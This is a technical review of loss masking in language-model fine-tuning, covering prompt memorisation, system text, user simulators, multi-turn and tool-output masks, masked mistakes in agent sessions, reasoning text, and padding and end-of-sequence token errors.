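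The control is limited to one model and one dataset, and it measures only overlap in wording. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu et al., 2025) found that string matching undercounted extractable training data by a factor of at least ten. For example, it missed a maths question that the model reproduced with the same wording but different answer options. So a model trained with masked queries might still reveal what its users ask about.

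### Which tokens a model has to memorise

A token can carry loss and still not be memorised. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted fake records that each contained a random four-digit code, then fine-tuned models with loss on the responses only. The code was always in the response, so it always carried loss. In some runs it also appeared in the input, and in others the researchers blanked it out there.

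They then hid the code from the input and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the true code has rank $r$, its exposure is

$$\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

Exposure has a maximum of 13.29, and random guessing would give a median of about 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, trained to classify banking queries, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the code was hidden in the training input. When the code was visible there, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. Those models had learned to copy the code from the input, so if the researchers put in a different code, the model wrote that one.

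The gradient of the cross-entropy probably explains the difference. Once a model can copy the code, it gives each digit a probability near 1, so the gradient on those digits is close to zero and doesn't train the model to connect the code with the customer. The model has to memorise a token that carries loss when it can't work the token out from the preceding text.

User queries that carry loss are in that position. Little comes before them except the system text, so the model has nothing to copy a name or an account number from. By the same reasoning, whole-sequence loss should make a model memorise a code that appears in the input, because it would have to predict the code's first appearance. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test this, but the masked control in the backdoor study is consistent with it.

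Masking the prompt doesn't protect a secret that appears only in the response, and it may not fully protect the prompt either. Barbero and colleagues examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but doesn't train the model to predict the question. Yet many training questions became more likely, some rising in probability from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the model reproduced some of them verbatim. The researchers don't know why. The model may have become more likely to write maths questions in general. Comparing the training questions with similar ones left out of training could test this.

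Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal data that appears only in inputs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries, then prompted it with the 50 tokens before a person's name and the name's first letter. The original model completed 25 names correctly, and the fine-tuned models averaged 46 over five runs. But the number of different names completed correctly hardly changed (15 before, 14 after), and one run with 91 correct completions accounts for much of the rise. Szep and colleagues don't report whether the input tokens carried loss, so we can't tell from this experiment whether models leak text that was masked from the loss.

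### Does a less likely prompt mean a less well understood one?

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured the log-probabilities that their Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models assigned to the prompts and responses in Tülu-v2. After response-only training, the average log-probability of a prompt token was lower than in the base model. The log-probability of the responses, given the prompts, barely changed except in Mistral. With the best-scoring loss weights, prompts became likelier in the Llama and Gemma models, and were then about as likely as responses. Prompts became almost no likelier in Mistral, because its best setting had a prompt weight of zero.

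They suggest that response-only training may damage the model's comprehension of instructions. The probability of a whole conversation splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Response-only loss trains $p(y \mid x)$ and leaves $p(x)$ unconstrained. An assistant uses only $p(y \mid x)$, since the user supplies the prompt. A fall in $p(x)$ shows that the model has become worse at predicting what a user will type, but it may still interpret the prompt correctly when given it.

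The rise under weighted training is also unsurprising. The prompts came from those models' training data, so minimising the loss would raise their likelihood, and some of the rise could be memorisation.

Models trained with low response weights tended to score better on IFEval and to be less sensitive to rewording, which gives the comprehension hypothesis some support. But both patterns could have other causes, such as less overfitting to the responses, so the measurements so far show worse prediction without settling the question of comprehension. A better test would be to measure prompt likelihood on unseen instructions across all 525 models and see whether it predicts IFEval scores among models with similar response likelihoods.

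### System text

Queries differ between conversations, but many training sets use the same system prompt in all of them. If that prompt carries loss, the model soon learns to reproduce it, and the loss on its tokens falls to near zero.

This makes the training log misleading. Suppose each example has 500 system tokens, 50 user tokens and 150 response tokens, with average losses of 2, 2 and 1. The average over the whole sequence is

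$$\frac{500 \times 2 + 50 \times 2 + 150 \times 1}{700} \approx 1.79$$

Once the model has memorised the system prompt, the first term falls to zero and the average drops to about 0.36, even if the model has learned nothing about the users' messages or the responses. Response-only loss would stay at 1. Developers therefore can't compare the reported losses of two runs with different masks, and should log the loss on responses separately.

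The effect on the weights is probably smaller, since a memorised system prompt contributes almost no gradient. Its 500 tokens still count when the loss is averaged, so the gradient from the other 200 tokens is two sevenths of what it would be if the system text were masked. An optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels this constant factor.

Memorised system text may be a concern if it is confidential. A model might repeat its system prompt to a user whether or not the text carried loss in training. A model that has memorised the text might also reproduce it when it isn't in the prompt, for instance after the developer releases the weights or reuses the model with different instructions.

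There is little direct evidence on any of this. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the whole prompt one weight, and Schwarzschild and colleagues masked system messages in every run. Their blanked-out codes do suggest that a model would memorise a shared system prompt quickly, since a few dozen repetitions were enough for arbitrary digits and such a prompt may appear thousands of times. This seems to conflict with Szep and colleagues' finding that their model memorised names in document headers, which were among the most frequent text in the hospital data, only at a learning rate about ten times higher. That finding would be odd if the headers carried loss, so they may not have.

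Some developers train on many different system prompts so that the model learns to follow new ones. Loss on these prompts should have much the same effect as loss on user queries. Testing whether it helps would require training the same model twice, changing only the loss mask on the system text, and comparing how well the two versions follow unseen system prompts.

### Training on the user's turns alone

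Some researchers reverse the usual mask to build user simulators, models that play the human in a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant without recruiting people. Developers have usually asked an existing assistant to play the user. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants are poor at this because they write predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages.

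*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama base models on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. The models learn to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wants. They also learn to produce a special token that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

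The table gives each model's perplexity on user messages it had not trained on, without the summary. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. PRISM is a second set of conversations, from a different source.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Instruct | 26.1 | 35.0 |
| UserLM-1b | 8.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.3 | 90.0 |
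| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 | 14.9 |

A perplexity of 5.6 corresponds to a typical probability of 18% per token, compared with 4% for the 8B Instruct model. Training on user turns teaches something that ordinary assistant training doesn't.

The table also complicates the claim that instruction tuning makes prompts less likely, since both Instruct models predict user messages better than their base models do. The base figures may mostly reflect unfamiliarity with the chat format. The 8B base model does much worse than the 1B one on WildChat, which is otherwise hard to explain. Naous and colleagues also chose the instructions for the assistant models partly by how much they lowered perplexity.

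A detector of machine-written text gave UserLM-8b's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. In a test where the assistant says it doesn't know the answer to the user's multiple-choice question, UserLM-8b stayed in the role of user 94% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 39% of the time and otherwise started answering the question itself. Starting from a base model also produced better user simulators than starting from an Instruct model.

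The evidence doesn't justify blaming all this on masking, because finished assistants have been through much more than response-only SFT, and Naous and colleagues didn't compare assistants trained with and without loss on user text. Their results do show that a model can be good at answering users without being able to write as one. A developer who wants both abilities could use whole-sequence loss and have the model continue from a user header, but the simulated users might then repeat what real users wrote. A simulator trained on private conversations carries the same risk.

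When GPT-4o helped simulated users with maths and coding tasks, it scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversations, but some of it may come from changes to the task. UserLM-8b passed on somewhat less of the required information and was far more likely to add its own requirements (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a new name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands.

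Fine-tuning on conversations with the roles flipped has since become a standard way to build user simulators, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). UserLM-2.0, introduced in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), also starts from supervised fine-tuning. But *HumanLM* (2026) argues that most simulators imitate surface patterns and style without capturing the beliefs and emotions behind them. Its alternative uses reinforcement learning to train the model to describe the user's state of mind as well as write the message. In a study with 111 participants, its messages came closest to what real users wrote. If that criticism is right, even a model trained only on user messages can predict them well without a good grasp of what the user wants, which is another reason not to treat prompt likelihood as a measure of comprehension.

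## Which parts of a long conversation or tool-using session should carry loss?

Most of the experiments so far treat a training example as one prompt followed by one response. A longer conversation contains several replies, and each is both text the model should learn to write and context for later replies. If the model can use tools, the record also contains search results and error messages that neither the user nor the model wrote.

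### Every reply, or only the last?

In a conversation with four user messages of 50 tokens each and four replies of 150 tokens each, the developer can put loss on the last reply or on all four. The developer can also split the conversation into four samples, each ending in a different reply, and put loss only on the final reply of each sample.

| Arrangement | Tokens processed | Tokens carrying loss |
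|---|---|---|
| One sample, loss on the last reply | 800 | 150 |
| One sample, loss on every reply | 800 | 600 |
| Four samples, loss on the last reply of each | 2,000 | 600 |

The four samples are 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens long, so the model processes the first exchange four times. A single pass over the whole conversation gives the same token losses while processing only 40% as many tokens. The losses match because each position attends only to earlier positions, so the third user message doesn't affect predictions in the second reply. With $N$ exchanges of equal length, splitting the conversation multiplies the tokens processed by $(N+1)/2$. The two arrangements may still weight the replies differently, depending on how the trainer averages the losses.

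Last-turn loss on the unsplit conversation excludes 450 of the 600 reply tokens. Meta similarly zeroed the loss on earlier turns for part of Llama 2's training in 2023, because the way it built those conversations left the earlier replies inconsistent with the system text. A more general reason to exclude earlier turns would be that early replies are often bad. In logs of real chats, a user may write a second message because the first reply was wrong, and loss on every turn also trains the model to write that wrong reply.

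How often this happens depends on the data. *ReSURE* (2025), a method for fine-tuning on conversations of uneven quality, starts from nearly the opposite observation, that early turns tend to be short and easier to match to a reference response. It tracks running statistics of the loss at each conversation depth and gives less weight to samples that look unreliable by comparison. If only some replies are bad, masking or down-weighting them wastes less data than masking every turn but the last.

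There is little direct evidence on whether to put loss on earlier replies as well as the final one. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, cites work from 2024 that put loss on all turns and got more coherent outputs and more efficient training. That loss also included a KL-divergence term, which measures the distance between two sets of predictions, so the gains may not have come from the extra turns. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* compares loss on the final turn with loss on every token, including the characters' biographies and the other speaker's lines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on earlier replies. Without evidence that the early replies are bad, the lower compute per trained token favours putting loss on all replies.

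### Tool outputs

Suppose a user asks which file in a folder is the largest. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the sequence, and the model replies using the result. The command is a tool call, and the result is a tool output, which researchers often call an observation. In use, the model has to write the tool calls but never the outputs, so the standard practice is to put loss on the calls and mask the outputs.

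*AgentMath* (2025), which describes a maths model that runs code, masks the interpreter's outputs so that the model doesn't memorise results the interpreter will compute anyway. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a 2-billion-parameter model, adds that search results are noisy and repetitive, and that training on them could lead the model to invent results. Invented results, like invented user messages, are a problem only if the software lets the model keep writing after its turn ends.

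The largest measured effect comes from reinforcement learning, not SFT. *Search-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine, rewarding correct answers. Masking the retrieved passages from the loss raised the average rate of exactly correct answers over seven datasets from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains on all seven. *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found a smaller gain, from 34.5% to 36.1%, with identical scores on two of the seven datasets.

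These results don't carry over directly to SFT, because loss on a retrieved passage means something different in reinforcement learning. Leaving aside some refinements, each token there contributes

$$-A_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where the advantage $A_t$ is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. After a failed attempt, the unmasked loss trains the model to make the text of the retrieved encyclopaedia passages less likely, although the passages may have been perfectly good. SFT always pushes the probability of its targets up. *SSRL* (2025) complicates the picture further. Its model writes its own "search results" from memory, and masking them still improved performance, so the trouble in reinforcement learning isn't only that text from outside enters the loss.

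*Youtu-LLM* tests masks in a setting closer to SFT. This is mid-training, a large-scale stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses the same cross-entropy loss. For sessions in which a model researches a question online, the paper compares masks on a benchmark of agent skills. Training with loss on every token gave a planning score of 33.7%, compared with 35.7% for a model that never saw these sessions. Masking the tool outputs brought planning back to 35.2% and raised the score for choosing actions from 36.8% to 38.6%. Also masking the system text and user queries gave the best average score, 29.6%, compared with 27.5% for the unmasked model and 26.2% for the model without the sessions.

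The mask mattered less for other kinds of session. It clearly improved results on maths, but added only 0.4 points on general tool use and made hardly any difference on code. The developers suggest that training with loss on the environment's responses teaches a model something about how code behaves, which may offset the noise. They still masked these responses for consistency.

Commands that an agent uses to inspect its environment should carry loss like any other tool call. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) masked turns containing "observation commands", which appear to be the agent's own inspection commands, not the text they return. Masking half of the task-relevant turns cut a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 20.6% to 17.6%, while masking the same number of observation turns at random cut it to 19.1%. Since the experiment appears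 to have masked commands, it doesn't seem to be evidence against masking tool outputs.

### Training the model to predict its environment

The opposing view is that predicting a tool's output teaches the model what its actions do. An agent that can foresee the result of deleting a file has a better basis for deciding whether to delete it. Early Experience, a method from 2025, collects new interactions and trains the model to predict their outcomes before training it on expert actions. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested a simpler version that needs no new data. They left the system text and the user's task masked and put loss on the tool outputs already present in expert sessions:

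$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{actions}} c_t + \lambda \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{outputs}} c_t}{N_{\text{actions}} + \lambda N_{\text{outputs}}}$$

The actions are everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and each $N$ is a token count. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the usual mask. The paper's main method uses $\lambda = 1$, so outputs, which made up about 45% of the corpus, get nearly half the token weight.

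They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions, then trained each model further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. They tested the models on the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each. In the table, "one attempt" is the average success rate, and "sixteen attempts" is the share of tasks solved at least once. The first figure in each pair is for the usual mask, and the second is for loss on tool outputs as well. ECHO is a variant of the reinforcement-learning stage that also adds a small loss on tool outputs.

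| Model | Stage | One attempt (%) | Sixteen attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | After SFT | 4.5 → 4.4 | 16.9 → 18.0 |
| 4B | After GRPO | 5.6 → 7.2 | 18.0 → 19.1 |
| 4B | After ECHO | 5.9 → 5.9 | 18.0 → 20.2 |
| 8B | After SFT | 9.2 → 7.9 | 24.7 → 22.5 |
| 8B | After GRPO | 12.3 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 27.0 |
| 8B | After ECHO | 9.6 → 11.4 | 25.8 → 24.7 |

A developer who stops after SFT has little reason here to unmask the outputs, since doing so made the 8B model slightly worse and barely changed the 4B model. The benefit appears after reinforcement learning, when the 8B model succeeded less often per attempt but solved more tasks at least once. Intermediate weights fit this pattern. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the share of tasks solved within eight attempts rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while the one-attempt rate fell from 12.3% to 11.4%, 11.0% and 11.0%.

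Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. At the start of SFT, the gradients from actions and outputs point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 steps they are nearly at right angles, so training on actions no longer helps the model predict outputs. By the end, the model trained with the usual mask, on actions only, predicted terminal output worse than the original model. The model trained on both also kept more variety in the arguments, flags and file paths of its commands, which helps when it can try a task many times. Sampling more randomly from the actions-only model didn't close the gap.

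The explanation is plausible, but one control counts against its central claim. The researchers replaced the real outputs with unrelated server logs in a matching format, which can't teach the model what its commands do. After SFT, that model succeeded on 7.9% of attempts, the same as with the real outputs. With outputs shuffled in from other terminal sessions, the success rate was only 3.7%, perhaps because those outputs looked relevant and misled the model about the state of its task. Neither version went through GRPO, the stage where the benefit appears, so we don't know whether the benefit depends on learning what commands do or would come from predicting any extra text.

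The 8B results also reverse under ECHO, where loss on outputs during SFT helped with one attempt and hurt with sixteen. The reported margins of error include chance variation between attempts but not between training runs, and the 3.4-point gain at sixteen attempts is only three tasks out of 89. The largest gain elsewhere was on a code-editing benchmark, where loss on outputs raised the 4B model's one-attempt score from 9.7% to 13.9% after GRPO but lowered it from 10.2% to 9.1% with ECHO. Repeating the main comparison with several seeds would be more informative than analyzing these runs further.

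The type of tool probably also matters. A command largely determines what the terminal prints next, so predicting the output requires some grasp of the command, but a search query determines little about the wording of the pages it returns. This would fit the *Youtu-LLM* results, in which masking helped on web research and made little difference on code. Outputs that contain private files or customer records are a poor choice for loss whichever tool produced them, as are private prompts.

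### Can a model learn the recovery without the mistake?

Even a successful session usually contains mistakes. An agent calls a function with the wrong arguments, reads the error message and tries again. Deleting such sessions removes the examples of recovery, and training on them in full teaches the model to make the mistakes. Partial masking is an attempt to avoid both problems. If $h$ is the session so far, $e$ the mistaken command, $o$ the error message and $f$ the fix, then the model's part of the log-probability is

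$$\log p(e \mid h) + \log p(f \mid h, e, o)$$

Masking a mistaken command removes the loss on its tokens but keeps the loss on the fix. The command and the error message stay in the context, so the model still learns to write the fix in response to them.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) tests this on agents that analyse satellite images by writing code. The developers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 1,200 sessions from 12 tasks in three ways. The first used only error-free expert sessions. The other two used successful sessions that contained mistakes and recoveries, one with loss on everything the agent wrote and the other with the mistaken turns masked.

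| Model | Training | Tasks solved (%) | Turns that cause an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| 4B | Error-free sessions | 33.5 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Mistakes carry loss | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 4B | Mistakes masked | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| 8B | None | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B | Error-free sessions | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| 8B | Mistakes carry loss | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| 8B | Mistakes masked | 46.6 | 18.0 |

The models trained on flawless sessions made errors more often than before training, probably because they had no examples of what to do after an error and so kept failing. Including recoveries in the training sessions cut the error rate by 20 to 34 points even when the mistakes carried loss, and masking the mistakes cut it by another five or six. The gain in tasks solved from masking is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 176 tasks, so masking added about seven solved tasks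 for the 4B model and three for the 8B.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) used a similar mask to train agents that fix real software bugs. Masking mistaken steps raised the share of issues resolved from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8B model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32B model. The gains were slightly larger, 2.4 and 3.0 points, when the developers didn't also order the training data by difficulty. The test had 500 issues, so each gain is only 10 to 15 issues, but masking helped in all four comparisons.

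*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The researchers had a small Llama 2 agent attempt household, shopping and science tasks while a much larger model flagged wrong steps and supplied corrections. They added the resulting 708 sessions to about 2,800 expert ones. Masking the flagged steps raised the average score only from 0.665 to 0.672. It helped most on unfamiliar science tasks (0.576 to 0.660) and hurt on familiar household tasks (0.816 to 0.716). The researchers suggest that the household tasks tolerate mistakes, so a model that has learned some wrong actions explores more. Adding the corrected sessions had a larger effect than masking, since a model trained only on the full set of expert sessions averaged 0.636.

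A model can learn to recover from a mistake even when the mistake itself is masked, and training on the recoveries seems to help more than masking the mistakes. Masking only keeps training from making a mistake more likely. It doesn't teach the model to avoid the mistake, which the model may still make because of earlier training.

Masking mistakes also requires identifying them. *SWE-Lego* searches the terminal output for error messages, but ignores errors that occur while the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests. A failing test is often what the agent was looking for, so masking that step would remove a good action. *Let It Flow* (2025), on an agent model called ROME, describes zeroing the loss on any turn whose tool call fails. Such rules miss mistakes that produce no error, such as buying a green brush when the customer asked for beige. Chen and colleagues' larger model can catch those,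 but this requires running it at every step and trusting its judgement.

### Reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final response. Because the model has to produce this reasoning itself, the reasoning normally carries loss in SFT, along with the response. A Hugging Face example for medical questions joins the reasoning and the final answer into one completion, and both carry loss by default. Masking the reasoning would train the model to write a good answer after reasoning it had not learned to produce. But the reasoning can dominate the loss. If 400 tokens of reasoning come before a 150-token response, the reasoning gets 73% of the token weight. Whether all of those tokens deserve equal weight is a separate question.

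Reasoning is harder to handle in conversations with several turns. *One-Pass to Reason* (2025) describes it as widely accepted practice to discard each turn's reasoning when the turn ends, leaving only the final responses in context for later turns. Suppose each reply in the four-turn example also has 400 tokens of reasoning. In use, the model starts its fourth reply after 650 tokens of conversation. If training kept all the earlier reasoning, the model would learn to write that reply after 1,850 tokens, including 1,200 tokens of reasoning that the chat template deletes in use. It might learn to rely on calculations in that deleted reasoning.

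Deleting the earlier reasoning from the training sequence as well fixes the context, but then loss should no longer be applied to every turn. The first three responses would appear without the reasoning that led to them, and loss on them would train the model to answer without reasoning first. The developer can mask those responses and train only on the last turn, or split the conversation into one sample per reply.

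The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches. The version of the model that answers directly is trained with loss on every assistant turn. The version that reasons first has loss only on the final turn and its reasoning. For this version, the developers unfold each conversation into up to five samples so that earlier replies also serve as targets. In the four-turn example, unfolding produces samples of 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, or 3,600 in total, compared with 2,400 for a single pass that keeps all the reasoning.

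*One-Pass to Reason* recovers much of the saving by duplicating response tokens in the sequence and changing the attention mask. One copy of a response follows its reasoning and carries loss. The other serves as context for later turns, which can't attend to the reasoning. The attention mask has to change because a loss mask alone wouldn't hide the reasoning from those turns.

An agent session with one user request and many tool calls has the same mismatch only if the template also deletes reasoning between tool calls. A developer can check this before choosing a mask by formatting a saved session exactly as the deployed software would and comparing it token by token with the training sequence.

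## What goes wrong when padding, end markers or template tokens are masked badly?

A training sequence contains padding, end markers and role headers as well as the text of the conversation. Training software usually adds these tokens and determines which of them carry loss. Masking mistakes rarely interrupt a run or show up in its log, so the developer notices them later, when the finished model keeps writing after its answer is complete or stops too early.

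Padding shouldn't carry loss because it isn't data. The amount of padding after a response depends only on which other examples share its batch. Many models don't have a padding token. As a user explains in *Why there is not pad token?*, a discussion of Llama 3, developers pretrain on full-length sequences, so they don't need one. Someone who later fine-tunes the model on conversations of uneven length does need one, and usually reuses the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

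### When padding and EOS are the same token

The table shows the correct labels for response-only loss and two incorrect versions, using a six-token sequence that ends with the response "Paris." and one padding token. With the shortcut, positions 5 and 6 have the same token ID.

| Position | Token | Correct label | All EOS tokens masked | Padding not masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | −100 | −100 | −100 |
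| 2 | ? | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 3 | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| 4 | . | . | . | . |
| 5 | EOS (end of response) | EOS | −100 | EOS |
| 6 | EOS (padding) | −100 | −100 | EOS |

The fourth column shows the common failure, which arises in the collator, the function that assembles examples into a batch. Hugging Face's *Data Collator* describes a collator that copies the input into the labels and sets padding to −100. It recognises padding by its ID, which EOS shares here, so it also masks the real EOS at position 5.

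The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests that masking every real EOS token weakens the model's existing habit of stopping. Training raises the EOS logit only where EOS is the target, and lowers it at every other position that carries loss. With the real EOS tokens masked, training only lowers the logit. It does so most strongly where EOS was already fairly likely, for example after a complete sentence in the middle of a response.

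This may be why the failure also affects models that used to stop properly. Clay-Atlas' blog post *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token* (2024) reports that OpenHermes, a chat model based on Mistral, no longer produced its end-of-turn marker in any test after fine-tuning. Other users with the same problem had suggested missing end markers in the dataset and the choice of padding token as possible causes.

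*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide to training summarisation models with human feedback, advises against the shortcut for this reason. It warns that a model trained this way often doesn't stop writing summary text, which could worsen such models' tendency to produce long outputs. With a separate padding token, the final models always learned to end their summaries.

Hugging Face's documentation has given conflicting advice. An older manual, *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, tells developers to use different tokens for padding and EOS, because otherwise the model may not predict EOS properly. *Causal language modeling* tells them to use EOS as the padding token, with the collator that masks padding. This does no harm in that guide's example, because the code joins all the texts, cuts them into blocks of 128 tokens and drops the remainder, so there is nothing to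 pad. Copying the line that sets the padding token into a script for padded conversations produces the result shown in the fourth column of the table.

Masking end markers doesn't always cause this failure. PereLluis13, in *PAD token set to EOS*, points out that a recipe from Hugging Face's alignment handbook reuses EOS as padding and so masks the end tokens in the chat template, yet the resulting model still seems to end its turns. Nobody in the discussion explains why. Masked markers remain in the context, so the model may be copying the pattern from the system and user turns before its reply, which end with the same marker. It may also have started with a tendency to stop that was strong enough to survive the training.

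### Two ways to keep the real EOS

The developer can give padding its own token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) pads with one of the model's unused reserved tokens, or with the unknown-text token for Llama 2 and Mistral, and keeps the loss on the EOS at the end of each sequence. In the Llama 3 discussion, a user suggests ending replies with the end-of-turn marker and padding with the end-of-text marker. Enlarging the model's vocabulary had caused an error for the person asking, and reusing an existing token also avoids that.

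The other fix is to mask by position. The software builds the labels before padding the sequence, then extends them with −100. PyTorch's fine-tuning library does this by padding the inputs and labels separately, each with its own filler value. Padding and EOS can then share an ID, because the code doesn't use the ID to decide what to mask.

Neither fix helps if the data has no end marker. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a report to the developers of Hugging Face's trainer, vwxyzjn traced some cases of endless generation to this problem. The trainer did not always add an EOS token to the examples, and when it didn't, the only EOS tokens in the batch were padding. vwxyzjn proposed a template that writes an EOS token after the last message, and checked the result using the attention mask, which is 1 for the new token. However, only the token's label would confirm that it carries loss.

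### Padding that carries loss

The last column of the table shows the opposite mistake, where padding carries loss. This trains the model to follow EOS with another EOS, which it never has to do in ordinary use because the software stops at the first one. The more noticeable effect is that padding lowers the average loss, just as a memorised system prompt does. If 824 padding tokens follow a 150-token response with an average loss of 1 per token, the reported loss soon falls to about 0.15, although the model is no better at writing responses. The gradient from the response shrinks in the same proportion, and AdamW can't fully correct for this because the amount of padding varies from batch to batch.

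Loss on padding does more damage in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Such a model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and has to decide how many to leave empty, so some developers deliberately train it to predict the EOS tokens used as padding. *VoidPadding* (2026) shows what can follow. If $\ell$ is the length of a response in the training data, the target at position $i$ of the response is EOS whenever the response has already ended, so

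$$p_i(\text{EOS}) = \Pr(\ell \le i - 1)$$

If training responses are padded with EOS and 60% of them have at most 200 tokens, EOS is the most likely token at every position from 201 onwards. A model that reproduces these frequencies may fill the later positions with EOS before it has written any of the answer, which limits the answer's length. The proposed remedy is to pad with a separate token and use EOS only to mark the end of the response.

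*BackPlay* (2026) reports this kind of early stopping in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, when most training examples were much shorter than the 1,024-token limit. Applying loss to only the first 16 EOS tokens after each response reportedly solved the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model that wrote in blocks of 64 tokens sometimes filled a whole block with EOS, working backwards from the last position. The developers banned EOS during generation and relied on the end-of-turn marker to end the text. They did not see the same behaviour in LLaDA under a comparable procedure, so it probably depends on the training data and the order in which the model fills positions.

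### When the model stops but the software doesn't

A chat model often has two end markers, one that separates documents in pretraining and one that ends each message in the chat template. The model can learn to produce the second marker perfectly and still appear unable to stop, because the software that runs it ends generation only at the first.

Hugging Face's current manual for its trainer warns that some base models, including Qwen's, come with a chat template whose end-of-turn marker doesn't match their EOS setting. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it tells developers to set EOS to the end-of-turn marker so that responses terminate correctly. Otherwise, the model may write its answer and its end-of-turn marker, then carry on with whatever usually follows in a conversation, such as a new user message, which a model trained with whole-sequence loss would be particularly good at producing.

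*eos and generate stopping*, from the documentation for the machine-learning framework Forgather, points to the model's generation settings, which list the token IDs at which the software should stop. If the list is empty, only the length limit ends the output, and if it contains the wrong ID, a correct end-of-turn marker has no effect.

A developer can tell this fault from a masking error by printing a runaway output with its special tokens visible. If the end-of-turn marker appears where the answer should end, correcting the generation settings is enough. If the marker never appears, the fault is more likely in the training data or labels, and the model needs further training.

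### Responses cut off before the end

Training software limits sequence length to save memory. By default, Hugging Face's trainer keeps the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence and discards the rest. With a 200-token prompt, any response longer than 823 tokens therefore loses its EOS. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, response-only loss has no tokens to train on.

Truncation removes the ends of long responses, so the model isn't trained on how they build towards a conclusion or where they stop. If most of the dataset consists of reasoning that runs to several thousand tokens and is cut off, the training data will contain very few end markers or final answers. People sometimes say that truncation teaches a model that long responses don't end, but that is slightly too strong. The last token before the cut has no target after it, so the model isn't trained to continue past the limit. The earlier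 targets are accurate, since the response didn't end at any of those points.

How a model behaves beyond the limit is hard to predict. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites a 2020 experiment on nested brackets in which a model trained without EOS handled sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. The researchers' explanation was that predicting EOS makes a model track length. Such a model might stop near the latest point at which EOS appeared in training, or it might run on. The paper also cites evidence that models trained on long captions often continue after covering everything relevant, so a model can overrun even when its end markers are intact.

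Adding an EOS after the cut would be worse, because it trains the model to stop mid-sentence. A user describes this fault in *T5 tokenizer's post-processor is suboptimal for truncated sequences for seq2seq finetuning*. The tokenizer for T5, an older Google model, adds EOS to every text, including truncated ones, and has no way to make this depend on the text's length.

The cleanest solution is to raise the length limit until nearly every example fits. Dropping the examples that don't fit keeps the end markers consistent but makes the dataset's responses shorter on average. Hugging Face's trainer can also split long examples into pieces when it packs sequences. The last piece keeps its EOS, but the model trains on that ending without the start of the conversation.

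*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to answer a question, criticise its answer and revise it if necessary. To teach the model when to stop or continue, it puts an EOS right after the critique in training examples where the first answer is correct, and deliberately omits it where the answer is wrong, so that the revision follows instead.

### Role headers and other template tokens

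Masking all template tokens as one group treats tokens the model must generate the same way as role headers, which it normally only receives as input. The model must generate the end-of-turn marker and usually any markers around reasoning or tool calls.

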